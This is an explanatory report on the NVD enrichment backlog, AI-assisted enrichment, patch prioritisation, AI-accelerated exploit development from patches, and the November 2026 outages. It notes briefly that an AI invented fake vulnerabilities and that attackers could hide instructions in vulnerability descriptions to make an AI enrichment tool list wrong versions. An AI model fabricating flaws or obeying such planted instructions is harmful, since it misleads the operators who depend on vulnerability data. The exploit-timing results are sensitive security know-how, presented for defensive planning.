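The flaw type (CWE-787 for Fernpack) helps developers look for the same mistake elsewhere in their code and helps researchers see which mistakes are common. Operators rarely need it to decide whether to install an update.

Analysts spend more than half of their time on product names, which follow a scheme called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). Fernpack's name would start with "cpe:2.3:a:fernpack:fernpack", where "a" stands for application and the next two parts are the vendor and the product. The analyst attaches a range of versions to the name, here from 3.0 up to but not including 4.2.1. If a product isn't in NIST's dictionary of names, the analyst has to add it first.

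### How a scanner misses a published flaw

Suppose a company has Fernpack 4.2.0 on one of its servers. The company's scanner lists the installed software, turns each item into a CPE name, and searches the NVD for matching records.

| | 19 May | 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the record | Fernpack 3.0 to 4.2.0 | Fernpack 3.0 to 4.2.0 |
| CPE name in the record | None | fernpack:fernpack, 3.0 up to 4.2.1 |
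| What the scanner looks up | fernpack:fernpack, 4.2.0 | fernpack:fernpack, 4.2.0 |
| Result | No match | CVE-1900-1042 |

For that week, the flaw was public and a fix was available, but the scanner showed no problem with the server. Although the description named the right product, the scanner checks only product names entered as separate data. Its result therefore looks the same whether a product has no known flaws or nobody has entered the product's name.

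Scanners that use other sources, such as package URLs or vendors' own advisories, could still have caught the flaw. But many tools depend on CPE names, and Energy Central reported in June 2025 that most CNAs left them out of their records. The five or six largest CNAs included them, at least for their own products.

Gaps in the data can also cause trouble for people who have fixed their software. The NVD's data feeds into security checks for card payments and for cloud services that sell to the US government. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (disclose.io, 2026) points out that auditors who see a flaw only through a scanner may think it is unresolved after the vendor has fixed it.

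### How the backlog built up

NIST relied on a single contractor for almost all enrichment. A larger company bought the contractor in January 2021. NIST had to award the next contract to a small business, so the contractor was no longer eligible. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement ready when the existing contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment nearly stopped.

The NVD was also short of money. CISA contributed about $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, roughly half of the NVD's funding, and nothing in 2024. The Inspector General wrote that the official in charge was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST's lawyers dispute this, saying the division did ask and received one-time sums of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, which did not cover the gap.

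In late May 2024, NIST announced a new contract and said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to the update log in NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June. To meet the goal, analysts needed to finish about 6,200 records a month, but they had never finished more than 5,000. The Inspector General estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have finished only about 5,300. The new analysts weren't fully trained until November, when NIST admitted that its September estimate had been "optimistic".

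CISA had started its own enrichment program, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. It added severity scores, flaw types and, at first, product names. The NVD began displaying some of this data in July, but its analysts still had to fill in every field themselves, because their internal system would otherwise have presented CISA's work as NIST's. NIST did not finish fixing this until March 2025.

The Inspector General counted at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies did the same work on the same flaw, and estimated the waste at about $200,000, or only about $10 a case. Both agencies used the same contractor. Some of the overlap was useful, because CISA was adding data in months when the NVD added very little. The bigger loss came in December 2024, when CISA stopped adding product names, partly because they took so long to write, leaving the NVD as the only federal source of them.

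Submissions rose by 32% in 2024, and Nextgov/FCW's *NIST's vulnerability database logjam is still growing despite attempts to clear it* (2025) reported that NIST's earlier pace was no longer enough to keep up. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the agency marked unenriched records published before 2018 as "Deferred". In June, NIST decided to stop scoring flaws that someone else had already scored, though some of its analysts were still scoring them in December.

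By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 records were waiting. The backlog had grown by about 740 a month since June 2024, even though 2025 was the NVD's most productive year.

Analysts were supposed to give priority to flaws that attackers were already using. But of 226 such flaws that CISA added to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2024 and 2025, after the stoppage began, 34% took more than one working day to enrich. The Inspector General chose the one-day standard because NIST hadn't set one. Federal agencies had two weeks to fix these flaws, so any delay used up part of that time.

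### The April 2026 policy

On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer aim to enrich every record. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), three groups now have priority:

- flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to enrich within one working day
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
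- flaws in "critical software" under a 2021 executive order, a category that includes operating systems, web browsers and backup software

All other records still enter the database, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same status to every backlogged record it had published before 1 March 2026, which removed most of the backlog from the queue without enriching any of it.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. It reanalyzes a changed record only if the change affects the added data. Anyone can email NIST to request a score, a new analysis or enrichment of a "Not Scheduled" record, and NIST will schedule the work "as resources allow".

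The policy closely follows the recommendations in a draft the Inspector General sent to NIST two weeks earlier. NIST accepted all six, although its lawyers complained that the draft ignored the agency's legal duties. One law requires NIST's director to assign severity ratings to flaws in open-source software. NIST conceded in its technical comments that the law may not require a separate calculation for every flaw, so the policy is probably legal.

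Fernpack's record came out five weeks after the change. It got its product name within a week because, in this example, a federal agency uses the library. If only private companies used it, the record would probably still have no product name. A company could email NIST to ask for enrichment, but only if it already knew about the flaw, and the companies that most need the product name are those whose scanners missed the flaw.

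### Three times the records, the same analysts

Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The table shows what happens if they keep working at that rate.

| | 2025 | 2026, at November's pace | November 2026 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CVE records | about 48,000 | about 124,000 | about 17,200 |
| Enriched at the 2025 rate | 42,000 | 42,000 | 3,500 |
| Share enriched | 88% | 34% | 20% |
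| Not enriched | 6,000 | 82,000 | 13,700 |

At this rate, the shortfall in November alone is larger than the backlog of June 2024.

The table assumes that the team stays the same size, each record takes as long as it did in 2025, and all the work goes into new records. The last assumption is doubtful, because some of the 42,000 may have been older records from the backlog. If a quarter of them were, analysts enriched only about two-thirds of 2025's new records. Each record may also take longer now, because each new CPE name takes work. NIST's Harold Booth said in April that new AI discovery tools were largely responsible for a growing number of these names, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

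Dropping severity scores would save less than 30% of analysts' time, because adding product names takes more than half of their hours and the two tasks together take about 80%. Without scoring, analysts could enrich at most about 60,000 records a year, which is less than half of 2026's total.

The new policy can therefore work only if the three priority groups make up at most a third to a half of all records. Known exploited vulnerabilities are a tiny share. But the priority list could easily develop its own backlog, because the federal government uses Windows, Linux, Oracle databases and Chrome, and the publishers of those products account for much of the 2026 surge.

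### Asking CNAs for better data

The simplest remedy is for CNAs to supply the product name and the score themselves. This would also free up the most time. If analysts no longer had to write product names, they could enrich at least 84,000 records a year. If they didn't have to write scores either, they would keep only a fifth of their current work and could handle about 210,000, well above the 2026 total. (These figures leave out the time needed to check what CNAs send, so the real gain would be smaller.)

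At the moment NIST makes this hard. Even large companies have trouble writing CPE names in the required format, and analysts then have to redo them. Vendors propose changes to the CPE dictionary by email, and an analyst processes each request by hand. According to *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, NIST is building a web console for outside contributions and revising the CPE standard, and it held a workshop on the revision in June. It is also considering whether to accept other kinds of product names, and package URLs would be an obvious choice.

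Only downstream companies know some of the missing data. In a pilot that began in April, suppliers add their own information to other organizations' CVE records, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). The maker of the backup appliances could use the pilot to report that Fernpack's flaw affects its product. That would help the hospital more than anything NIST's analysts could add, because the hospital knows it owns the appliance but has never heard of Fernpack.

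A vendor may score the flaws in its own products too low. NIST officials gave this as a reason to keep scoring independently, but the Inspector General said they provided no evidence of biased scores. Vendors also have information that NIST's analysts lack, because the analysts use only public sources. NIST can still replace a score that is clearly wrong. Instead of scoring every flaw twice, it could reasonably check a random sample of each vendor's scores, which would also provide evidence about bias.

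Complete severity and product data doesn't help if the flaw doesn't exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the software company JFrog found an AI had invented 54 of the 55 vulnerabilities published from one GitHub repository. The invented vulnerabilities still reached the NVD, and one had a severity score of 10. Whoever assigned those scores had only a description to rate. Someone has to check that the flaw is real before a CNA publishes the record.

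### Letting AI fill in the fields

NIST is developing an AI enrichment tool called V-etalon, which it plans to release on GitHub. In its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) on 17 September, the agency also presented early results from an AI agent that enriches NVD records.

AI is already about as good as people at assigning severity scores, partly because people often disagree about them. Research systems can predict a missing answer to one of the eight CVSS questions correctly about 89% of the time. If errors on the questions were independent, such a system would get all eight right for about 40% of flaws. The Inspector General's specialists matched on all eight for 12% of flaws, so by the same calculation they would have agreed on about 76% of individual answers. The 89% and 76% figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures agreement with an existing score and the second measures agreement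 between two people. The Inspector General also tried an AI model and found it about as inconsistent as the specialists.

Errors in product names do more damage than errors in severity scores. A score of 7.8 instead of 8.8 may not change what anyone does, but a wrong name hides the flaw from people who use the affected product and raises a false alarm for people who don't. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* warns that a model could produce wrong version ranges with great confidence, and that nobody audits the flaws a scanner doesn't report. Later models might learn from these errors if their training data includes earlier AI output. Because the AI has to read each vulnerability's description, attackers could also hide instructions there that make it list the wrong versions.

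Suppose an AI tool added severity and product data to the 82,000 records that analysts can't get to this year, and chose the wrong product for 2% of them (an invented rate). Scanners would have the wrong product for 1,640 records, but without the tool they would have no product name for any of the 82,000. Even a considerably worse tool would be an improvement, as long as users can tell its entries from those a person has checked.

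NIST could measure the error rate with fairly little work. If analysts checked 400 of these records at random, and the true rate was 2%, they would usually find a rate between 0.6% and 3.4%. At the 2025 pace, the check would take about a tenth of a month's work. disclose.io wants NIST to publish such error rates, label AI-written entries and set a deadline for answering correction requests. It also wants a person to review any entry that affects a compliance decision. That would be much harder at this volume because so many compliance checks use NVD data.

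### Buying the data or hiring more analysts

Some operators already get their data from sources other than the NVD. OpenCVE, for example, uses AI and manual curation to add missing vendor and product names, and several security companies sell more complete databases. These can help a company with the money and staff to use them, but a small hospital may not be able to afford one, and compliance rules often refer to the NVD specifically. Customers will also have trouble comparing results if databases name the same product differently.

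The Inspector General surveyed people who had signed an open letter in April 2024 complaining about the NVD's slowdown. Of those who answered, 75% said they relied on the NVD less than before, but 80% agreed that it provides data they can't get elsewhere. Since these were some of its harshest critics, their agreement suggests that commercial databases don't fully replace the NVD.

More analysts would help too, and the cost may be modest. The Inspector General estimated that cutting back on severity scores would free about $400,000 a year. If scoring takes less than 30% of the analysts' time, all their enrichment work costs at least $1.3 million a year, or about $32 a record. At that rate, enriching another 82,000 records would cost at least $2.6 million, since the figure leaves out managers, software and training. That minimum is less than the $3.8 million that CISA used to contribute.

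Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The team hired in May 2024 wasn't fully trained until November. If NIST had hired analysts in April 2026, they would have finished training in October, by which time the monthly number of new records had tripled. Jericho, who has written at length about running such databases, says the two biggest hurdles are the time analysis takes and a workload that never ends and keeps growing. New analysts would probably do more good checking data from CNAs and AI tools than writing every entry themselves.

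### What NIST asked the public

On 12 August, NIST published 30 questions about how to rebuild the NVD (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026). It asked which tasks AI can do and which need human review. It also asked whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores will be good enough when AI does much of the work (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026). Comments closed on 13 October.

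The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, responded jointly with the Software Safety Institute in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek. The paper proposes four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, of which the NVD is only one part. That is the right scale, because NIST can make its dictionary easier to use but can't require a CNA to include a product name. Only the CVE Program can do that, and its board answers to neither NIST nor the Commerce Department.

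NIST controls what it measures, and disclose.io asked it to report how long enrichment takes for records outside the priority groups, since NIST can easily report good figures for the few flaws it handles first. Under the current policy, NIST may never enrich most "Not Scheduled" records, but if it reported this, operators would at least know how much their scanners are missing.

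## Choosing which flaws to patch and installing the patches

The hospital in the Fernpack example waited two weeks for its monthly maintenance window before installing the appliance maker's update. Operators have to decide which patches to install first and how quickly, because a published flaw stays open to attack until it is patched, but a patch installed hastily can stop the system from working.

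### Four ways to decide what comes first

Most operators start from a scanner's list of open flaws, which may leave out flaws that have no product name in the NVD. Operators traditionally rank the list by CVSS severity score, which doesn't account for how likely an attack is. Almost half of this year's new flaws fall in the top two severity classes, so the score doesn't narrow the list much.

The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also forecasts the number of CVE records, publishes new estimates daily. In its test on data from October 2023, an operator who fixed every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would have fixed 57% of all published flaws, including 82% of those that attackers went on to use. An operator who instead fixed every flaw with an EPSS probability of at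 least 10% would have fixed less than 3% of all published flaws, including 63% of those that attackers used.

A catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities* (KEV), such as CISA's, lists flaws that attackers have already used. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes only after the first attack. The lists are short because few published flaws are known to be exploited. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers counted 1,363 exploited flaws among the 100,000 published this year, according to Reuters' *Patching in the AI age* (2026).

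*Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* (SSVC) is a decision tree from Carnegie Mellon University. An operator using CISA's version assesses whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether it would give them full control, and how much the affected system matters. The answers lead to an instruction such as "Act" (patch as soon as possible), "Attend" (patch sooner than usual) or "Track" (patch during ordinary maintenance).

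Suppose a large hospital has 1,000 open flaws and can patch 100 a month. Sixteen are in CISA's catalog, matching the median number that organizations had to patch in 2025, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Attackers will start using another four this month, which makes 20 dangerous flaws. If the hospital patches the 100 flaws with a critical severity score, it will fix eight of the 20, including one of the four new ones. If it instead patches the 100 that EPSS ranks highest, it will fix 15, including three of the new ones.

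| Method | Patched in the first month | Dangerous flaws fixed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | The 100 critical flaws | 8 |
| EPSS | The 100 most likely to be attacked | 15 |
| KEV, then severity | The 16 in the catalog, then 84 critical ones | 16 or 17 |
| KEV, then EPSS | The 16 in the catalog, then the 84 most likely to be attacked | 19 |
| SSVC | 7 marked "Act", 60 marked "Attend", 33 others | 15 |

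The SSVC row is based on two assumptions. The first is that three of the flaws in the catalog affect only the information screens in the lobby, so the tree puts them under "Track". The second is that SSVC also misses two of the four new flaws. Patching the screens later is sensible if they are on a separate network. If they aren't, an attacker who takes over a screen can try to reach the machines that matter, and the hospital has answered the question about importance wrongly. SSVC takes more work than the other methods because someone has to know what each system does, but unlike a ranked list, it shows which seven flaws can't wait for the next maintenance window.

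Ranking flaws by severity works less well as volume grows. If the hospital used to receive 100 new flaws a month and the number has risen in line with this year's CVE records, it now receives about 230. At least 100 of those will have a high or critical score, which is enough to use up the hospital's patching capacity, so it never reaches its older flaws.

Combining the methods works better. Digital Today cites a VentureBeat report on a filter that applied KEV, EPSS and CVSS together to 28,377 vulnerabilities, cutting the number that needed urgent patches by 95% while still catching 85.6% of those that attackers used. At those rates, the hospital would have 50 flaws to patch urgently and would miss about three of the 20 dangerous ones. The catch rate may be somewhat inflated, because KEV is itself a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

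A reasonable default is to patch the flaws in the catalog first, then go by EPSS, and move flaws up or down according to what the affected system does. But a single update often contains many fixes. Microsoft's monthly Windows update contains that month's Windows fixes in one package, so the hospital can't install only the 16 it wants. For Windows, the ranking mostly helps the hospital decide which machines to update first.

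### How a patch gives away the flaw

An attacker can locate a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, but must then build an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to attack a machine. Building one used to take scarce experts days or weeks, which gave operators time to install the patch. WannaCry spread 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and in a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

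In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and their colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much AI shortens this step. They gave several Claude models recent patches for Firefox and for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had no internet access and got three attempts at each flaw. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, with times measured from when the model received the patch.

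| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| What the model received | The changed source code, and the program before and after the fix | The compiled program before and after the fix, and Microsoft's public advisory |
| Flaws it could trigger to cause a crash | 14 | 18 |
| First crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Flaws it could fully exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Time until it had all eight exploits | About 12 hours | 18 hours |

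The figure of 18 hours comes from SecurityWeek. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

Neither test reproduced a whole attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, and an attacker would usually need another flaw to get from the browser into the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, so an attacker has to get in some other way first. Xiao and colleagues also note that attackers need time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit was the step that depended most on rare skills.

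Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic offered to the general public at the time, exploited two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones, even with its safeguards switched off. The tests date from June, so newer models can probably do more.

The Firefox results also show a problem with open-source releases. Mozilla adds a fix to its public code before shipping the version that contains it, and the median gap for these 18 patches was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit within an hour of receiving the public code change, but users would have waited more than two weeks for the fixed browser, and operators can't shorten that part of the wait.

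Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of them and built a full exploit for at least one. A crash falls well short of an attack, so this doesn't make the ratings worthless. But the ratings reflect which flaws human experts would find worth the effort to exploit, and EPSS learns from past attacks, so both may underrate flaws that used to take too much effort.

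Himanshu Anand, the critic of 90-day deadlines, took 30 minutes to turn a patch for React, a tool for building web pages, into an attack. He concludes that monthly patching is finished too, because it "assumes attackers are slower than your release train", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. But he bases this on one flaw that he chose himself. Anthropic's tests are more informative because they include the failures. Mythos Preview could not fully exploit 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws or 13 of the 21 Windows flaws within three attempts.

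### How long operators take

The best recent figures on patching come from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 13,000 organizations. The figures are for flaws in CISA's catalog, the ones operators have the most reason to fix quickly. CyberScoop reports that the median time to fully patch one was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organizations fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully patched, so the typical flaw stayed open longer than 43 days.

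These figures predate the 2026 surge because the data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out. According to Security Point Break (2026), organizations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of vulnerabilities in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, but the number of instances grew 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. If the two counts are comparable, the share that organizations fixed proactively fell from about 17% to 12%.

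Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates across an organization's computers, is much faster. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the computers and forces a restart on day 11. Eleven days is still about ten days longer than Mythos Preview needed to build its eight Windows exploits.

Operators have several reasons for installing patches slowly. An update can break other software that depends on the old behavior, so they have to test it with each combination of software they use. Installing a patch often means restarting the machine, which is easy for an office computer at night but not for a patient monitor or a chemical plant's control system. Many such devices have fixed maintenance windows, and some accept software only from the manufacturer.

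Sometimes there is no patch to install. More staff would not have brought the hospital its appliance update any sooner, and old systems may never get a patch. Many servers run unsupported versions of PHP, and patching them means first moving to a newer version, which can break the websites that run on them.

The hospital was responsible for half of the 28 days between Fernpack's fix and the hospital's update, so faster patching by operators would help with only part of the delay.

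### Larger updates and more people

In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", according to Hendrix and Faler. Microsoft issued 622 fixes in July, a record at the time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that October's update had about 1,400, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In November, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys, cited by Reuters.

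Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). At an assumed $150,000 a year each, the contractors alone would cost $150 million a year. Few operators could pay for anything similar, though hospitals, for example, run much of the same software as banks.

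Installing more patches also causes more outages, even if operators test every patch properly. Suppose each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage after normal testing. An operator who installs 100 patches a month has a 39% chance of at least one outage that month, and an operator who installs 230 has a 68% chance. If the operator installing 230 patches also skips some testing and the chance per patch rises to 2%, an outage that month is almost certain.

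### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November, large outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and Apple. Many people soon suspected rushed patches, but the evidence differs from case to case.

| Date | What failed | Cause given by the operator or its contractor | Evidence that security patching was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect that appeared under heavy load | None so far |
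| 13 November | US air traffic control network | Incompatible routers, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fiber | None so far |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in a hardware system | Statements from a senator's office and anonymous sources |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified network | Trouble during routine maintenance | A statement from the director of national intelligence |
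| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update | None beyond the timing |

The NSA outage has the clearest link to patching. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, connected the outage to work on patching PHP, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The two explanations are compatible, since installing patches is maintenance. If the work concerned October's PHP flaws, the agency was still dealing with them almost four weeks after the fix came out, so the patching may not have been rushed.

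A link between patching and the online banking delays at JPMorgan Chase has been suggested but not confirmed. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that the bank blamed a bug and said that other banks had trouble only with transactions involving Chase. A patch could have introduced the bug, though the bank has not said so. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches had played a part in the "banking outages". The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with the private talks, reported that bank executives had told Congress the same, but Stanciuc notes that The Next Web had not verified this. Executives may also find it easier to tell Congress that their bank was hurrying to protect customers than that its systems were fragile.

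The Microsoft outage came from an update that had not been rushed. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect in servers that handle traffic for its email service. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the defect to a July update that passed its tests and ran for more than three months without trouble. The tests had used weaker machines, on which the defect was less severe. Then planned maintenance took some servers out of service just as extra traffic arrived, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Users had trouble for almost 24 hours, according to the timeline in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's normal tools couldn't undo the update quickly because it was so old. Testing on the right hardware might have caught the defect, but a few more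 days of the same testing would not have.

The air traffic failure had the worst consequences, but it was also the least related to patching. Airlines canceled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the outage. The contractor L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). On 1 December, the Federal Aviation Administration still publicly described the root cause as under investigation.

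*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reported only that Apple's outage followed an internal update. It also quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said the outages had distinct causes. Rubio separately told reporters that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption.

Patching probably contributed to one of the five outages, may have contributed to two more, and has no known connection to the other two. This doesn't suggest a single wave of failures caused by AI-found flaws. The concern is still reasonable, because emergency patches go into software that other systems depend on. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better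 than letting it collapse.

### When to skip the testing

Steinhauer's comparison holds only if the bridge is likely to collapse. For many flaws, an attack in the next week is so unlikely that an outage is the greater danger.

Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs the hospital $100,000, and a week of testing lowers the chance to 0.5%. Testing then saves an average of $1,500 in outage costs. If a break-in would cost $5 million, whether to test first depends on how likely a break-in is during that week.

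| Chance of a break-in through this flaw during the week | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50,000 | Install now |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | Install now |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | Test first |

The dividing line is about 1 in 3,300. A flaw in CISA's catalog on an internet-facing machine is probably well above it, and most of the hospital's other 984 flaws are probably well below. If an outage would force the hospital to cancel operations, the hospital might put the outage's cost at $1 million, which would raise the line to 1 in 330.

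AI can change both the risk of waiting and the time needed for testing. If easier exploit development makes an attack ten times as likely, a flaw in the bottom row moves to the middle one, and the hospital should install the patch at once. But if AI tools cut testing from a week to a day, waiting to patch a flaw in the middle row costs only about $700, and testing is worthwhile again. Faster testing is therefore a better goal than less testing, though it requires money and a copy of the system to test on.

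### Monthly or continuous releases

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Operators like the schedule because they can plan staff and downtime around it, and one restart covers many fixes. But a fix finished the day after a release waits a month. If fixes are ready at random times, they wait about 15 days on average for a monthly release and three or four days for a weekly one.

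This wait matters most for open-source software, where attackers can read the fix while users wait for the release. Mozilla recently moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Microsoft's code is secret, so a Windows fix that waits for the next release doesn't reveal the flaw, though someone may still find the flaw independently in the meantime. Microsoft releases fixes for critical flaws and those already under attack without waiting for the monthly date, and it can install some fixes without a restart.

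More frequent releases also create work. Suppose the hospital needs ten hours to test any update, plus six minutes for each fix in it. With 100 fixes a month, it would spend 20 hours a month testing a single monthly release, 50 testing four weekly releases, and more than 300 testing daily releases. But when an update breaks something, it is easier to find the change responsible among 25 fixes than among 1,400.

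Frequent releases suit software that is easy to test and restart, such as a browser, but not an MRI scanner that the manufacturer has to recertify after each change. A vendor could serve both kinds of customer by releasing fixes as they are ready and also combining them into a tested monthly package. But attackers can study the early fixes, so customers who wait for the package take a greater risk than if every fix came out monthly.

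### Automatic updates

With automatic updates, the operator doesn't have to decide what to patch. Firefox downloads its fixes in the background, and the user only has to restart the browser. Automatic updating is almost certainly the best choice for home users and small offices, who would otherwise usually patch late or never.

A faulty automatic update can reach everyone at once. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Vendors reduce this risk by sending an update to a small group first and stopping the rollout if those machines fail. The first group tests the update for everyone else, but the wait leaves the last group exposed to the flaw for longest. The hospital could put office computers in the first group and update its clinical machines a few days later.

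Gradual rollout catches faults that appear immediately, but it would not have caught Microsoft's July defect, which appeared only after more than three months and an unusual amount of traffic.

### Protection while the patch waits

An operator who can't patch yet can often make the flaw harder to reach. The hospital could switch off the vulnerable feature, block suspicious traffic with a filter, or move the machine to a part of the network that outsiders can't access. These *temporary mitigations* may take minutes and are quick to undo if they cause trouble. They are often the only option for unsupported systems. The most drastic mitigation is to shut the system down, as the operators of some Wikipedia services did during October's PHP emergency.

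A filter usually blocks the known form of an attack, but attackers with AI tools can try many variations with little effort. Switching off a feature is more reliable but may interrupt someone's work. Separating a machine from the rest of the network protects it against many flaws at once, including ones nobody has reported. For medical devices and factory equipment, this is probably a better use of effort than a separate fix for each new flaw.

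Temporary measures can also become permanent by accident if staff see that a filter is in place for a flaw and so never install the patch. The hospital should give each temporary measure an end date and keep the flaw on its list until that date.

The hospital could have protected its backup appliance on 19 May, when Fernpack's flaw became public, by stopping the appliance from unpacking files from outside, but it would have needed to know that the appliance contained Fernpack. Some manufacturers supply a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a product, which would have let the hospital look this up two weeks before the update arrived.

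## Measuring whether defenders are ahead of attackers

The hospital in the Fernpack example installed its update on 16 June, 28 days after the flaw became public. Whether that was fast enough depends on when an attack came, if one came at all. Here are three possible dates:

| First attack | Did a fix exist? | Time to exploit, counted from publication on 19 May | Could it have hit the hospital? |
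|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May | No | −10 days | Yes |
| 29 May | Yes, but not for the hospital's appliance | 10 days | Yes |
| 8 July | Yes | 50 days | No |

Each attack would add one entry to a list of exploited flaws, though the hospital was already safe by the last date. "Ahead" can mean at least five things, each with its own measure.

| Defenders are ahead if | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
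| Maintainers fix flaws before attackers use them | Share of exploited flaws attacked before a fix or publication | Misses attacks nobody noticed |
| Attackers use few of the published flaws | Exploited flaws divided by published flaws | Falls when people publish more records |
| Operators patch before attacks start | Time to exploit compared with time to patch | Averages hide the fastest attacks |
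| Attackers rarely find flaws first | Zero-days per year | Changes as old attacks come to light |
| Attacks do little harm | Money lost, services interrupted, people hurt | Hard to trace to a single flaw |

Damage matters most to the public, but the two main studies of 2026 don't measure it. The Windows flaw behind WannaCry would count the same in them as a flaw in a small website plugin. The number of zero-days may be a better guide to harm than the share of flaws exploited. VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 first became known through zero-day attacks.

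### VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, covers 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June, whatever year they were published. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVE records rose by 45%. Exploited flaws therefore fell to 1.4% of new records, from 1.9% a year earlier and a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

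Garrity also combined a Berkeley research group's list of flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery with Garrity's own list. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%. Only one of the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been attacked. Garrity concluded that AI discovery was no more dangerous than other discovery and that its effect so far was "real but modest".

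Comparing 1.3% with 1.4% is misleading, though, because the 1.4% is the number of exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of new records. Of the 495 exploited flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year. Excluding those, attackers used at most 1% of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in those six months. AI-credited flaws may therefore have attracted somewhat more attacks than other new flaws, unless many of the 1,061 date from earlier years. Only 14 AI-credited flaws were exploited, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%.

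The study's most interesting numbers measure how soon attacks came. The 2025 column below shows half of that year's total, to match the length of the other period.

| From CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32 days to a year | 114 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years | 46 | 56 |
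| More than 2 years | 114 | 92 |
| All | 442 | 495 |

VulnCheck combines the first two rows, which total about 200 flaws, and describes early exploitation as steady. But attacks on or before publication fell by 9%, while attacks in the month after it rose by 88%. This is consistent with attackers getting faster at using flaws that other people had published. The median time from publication to exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

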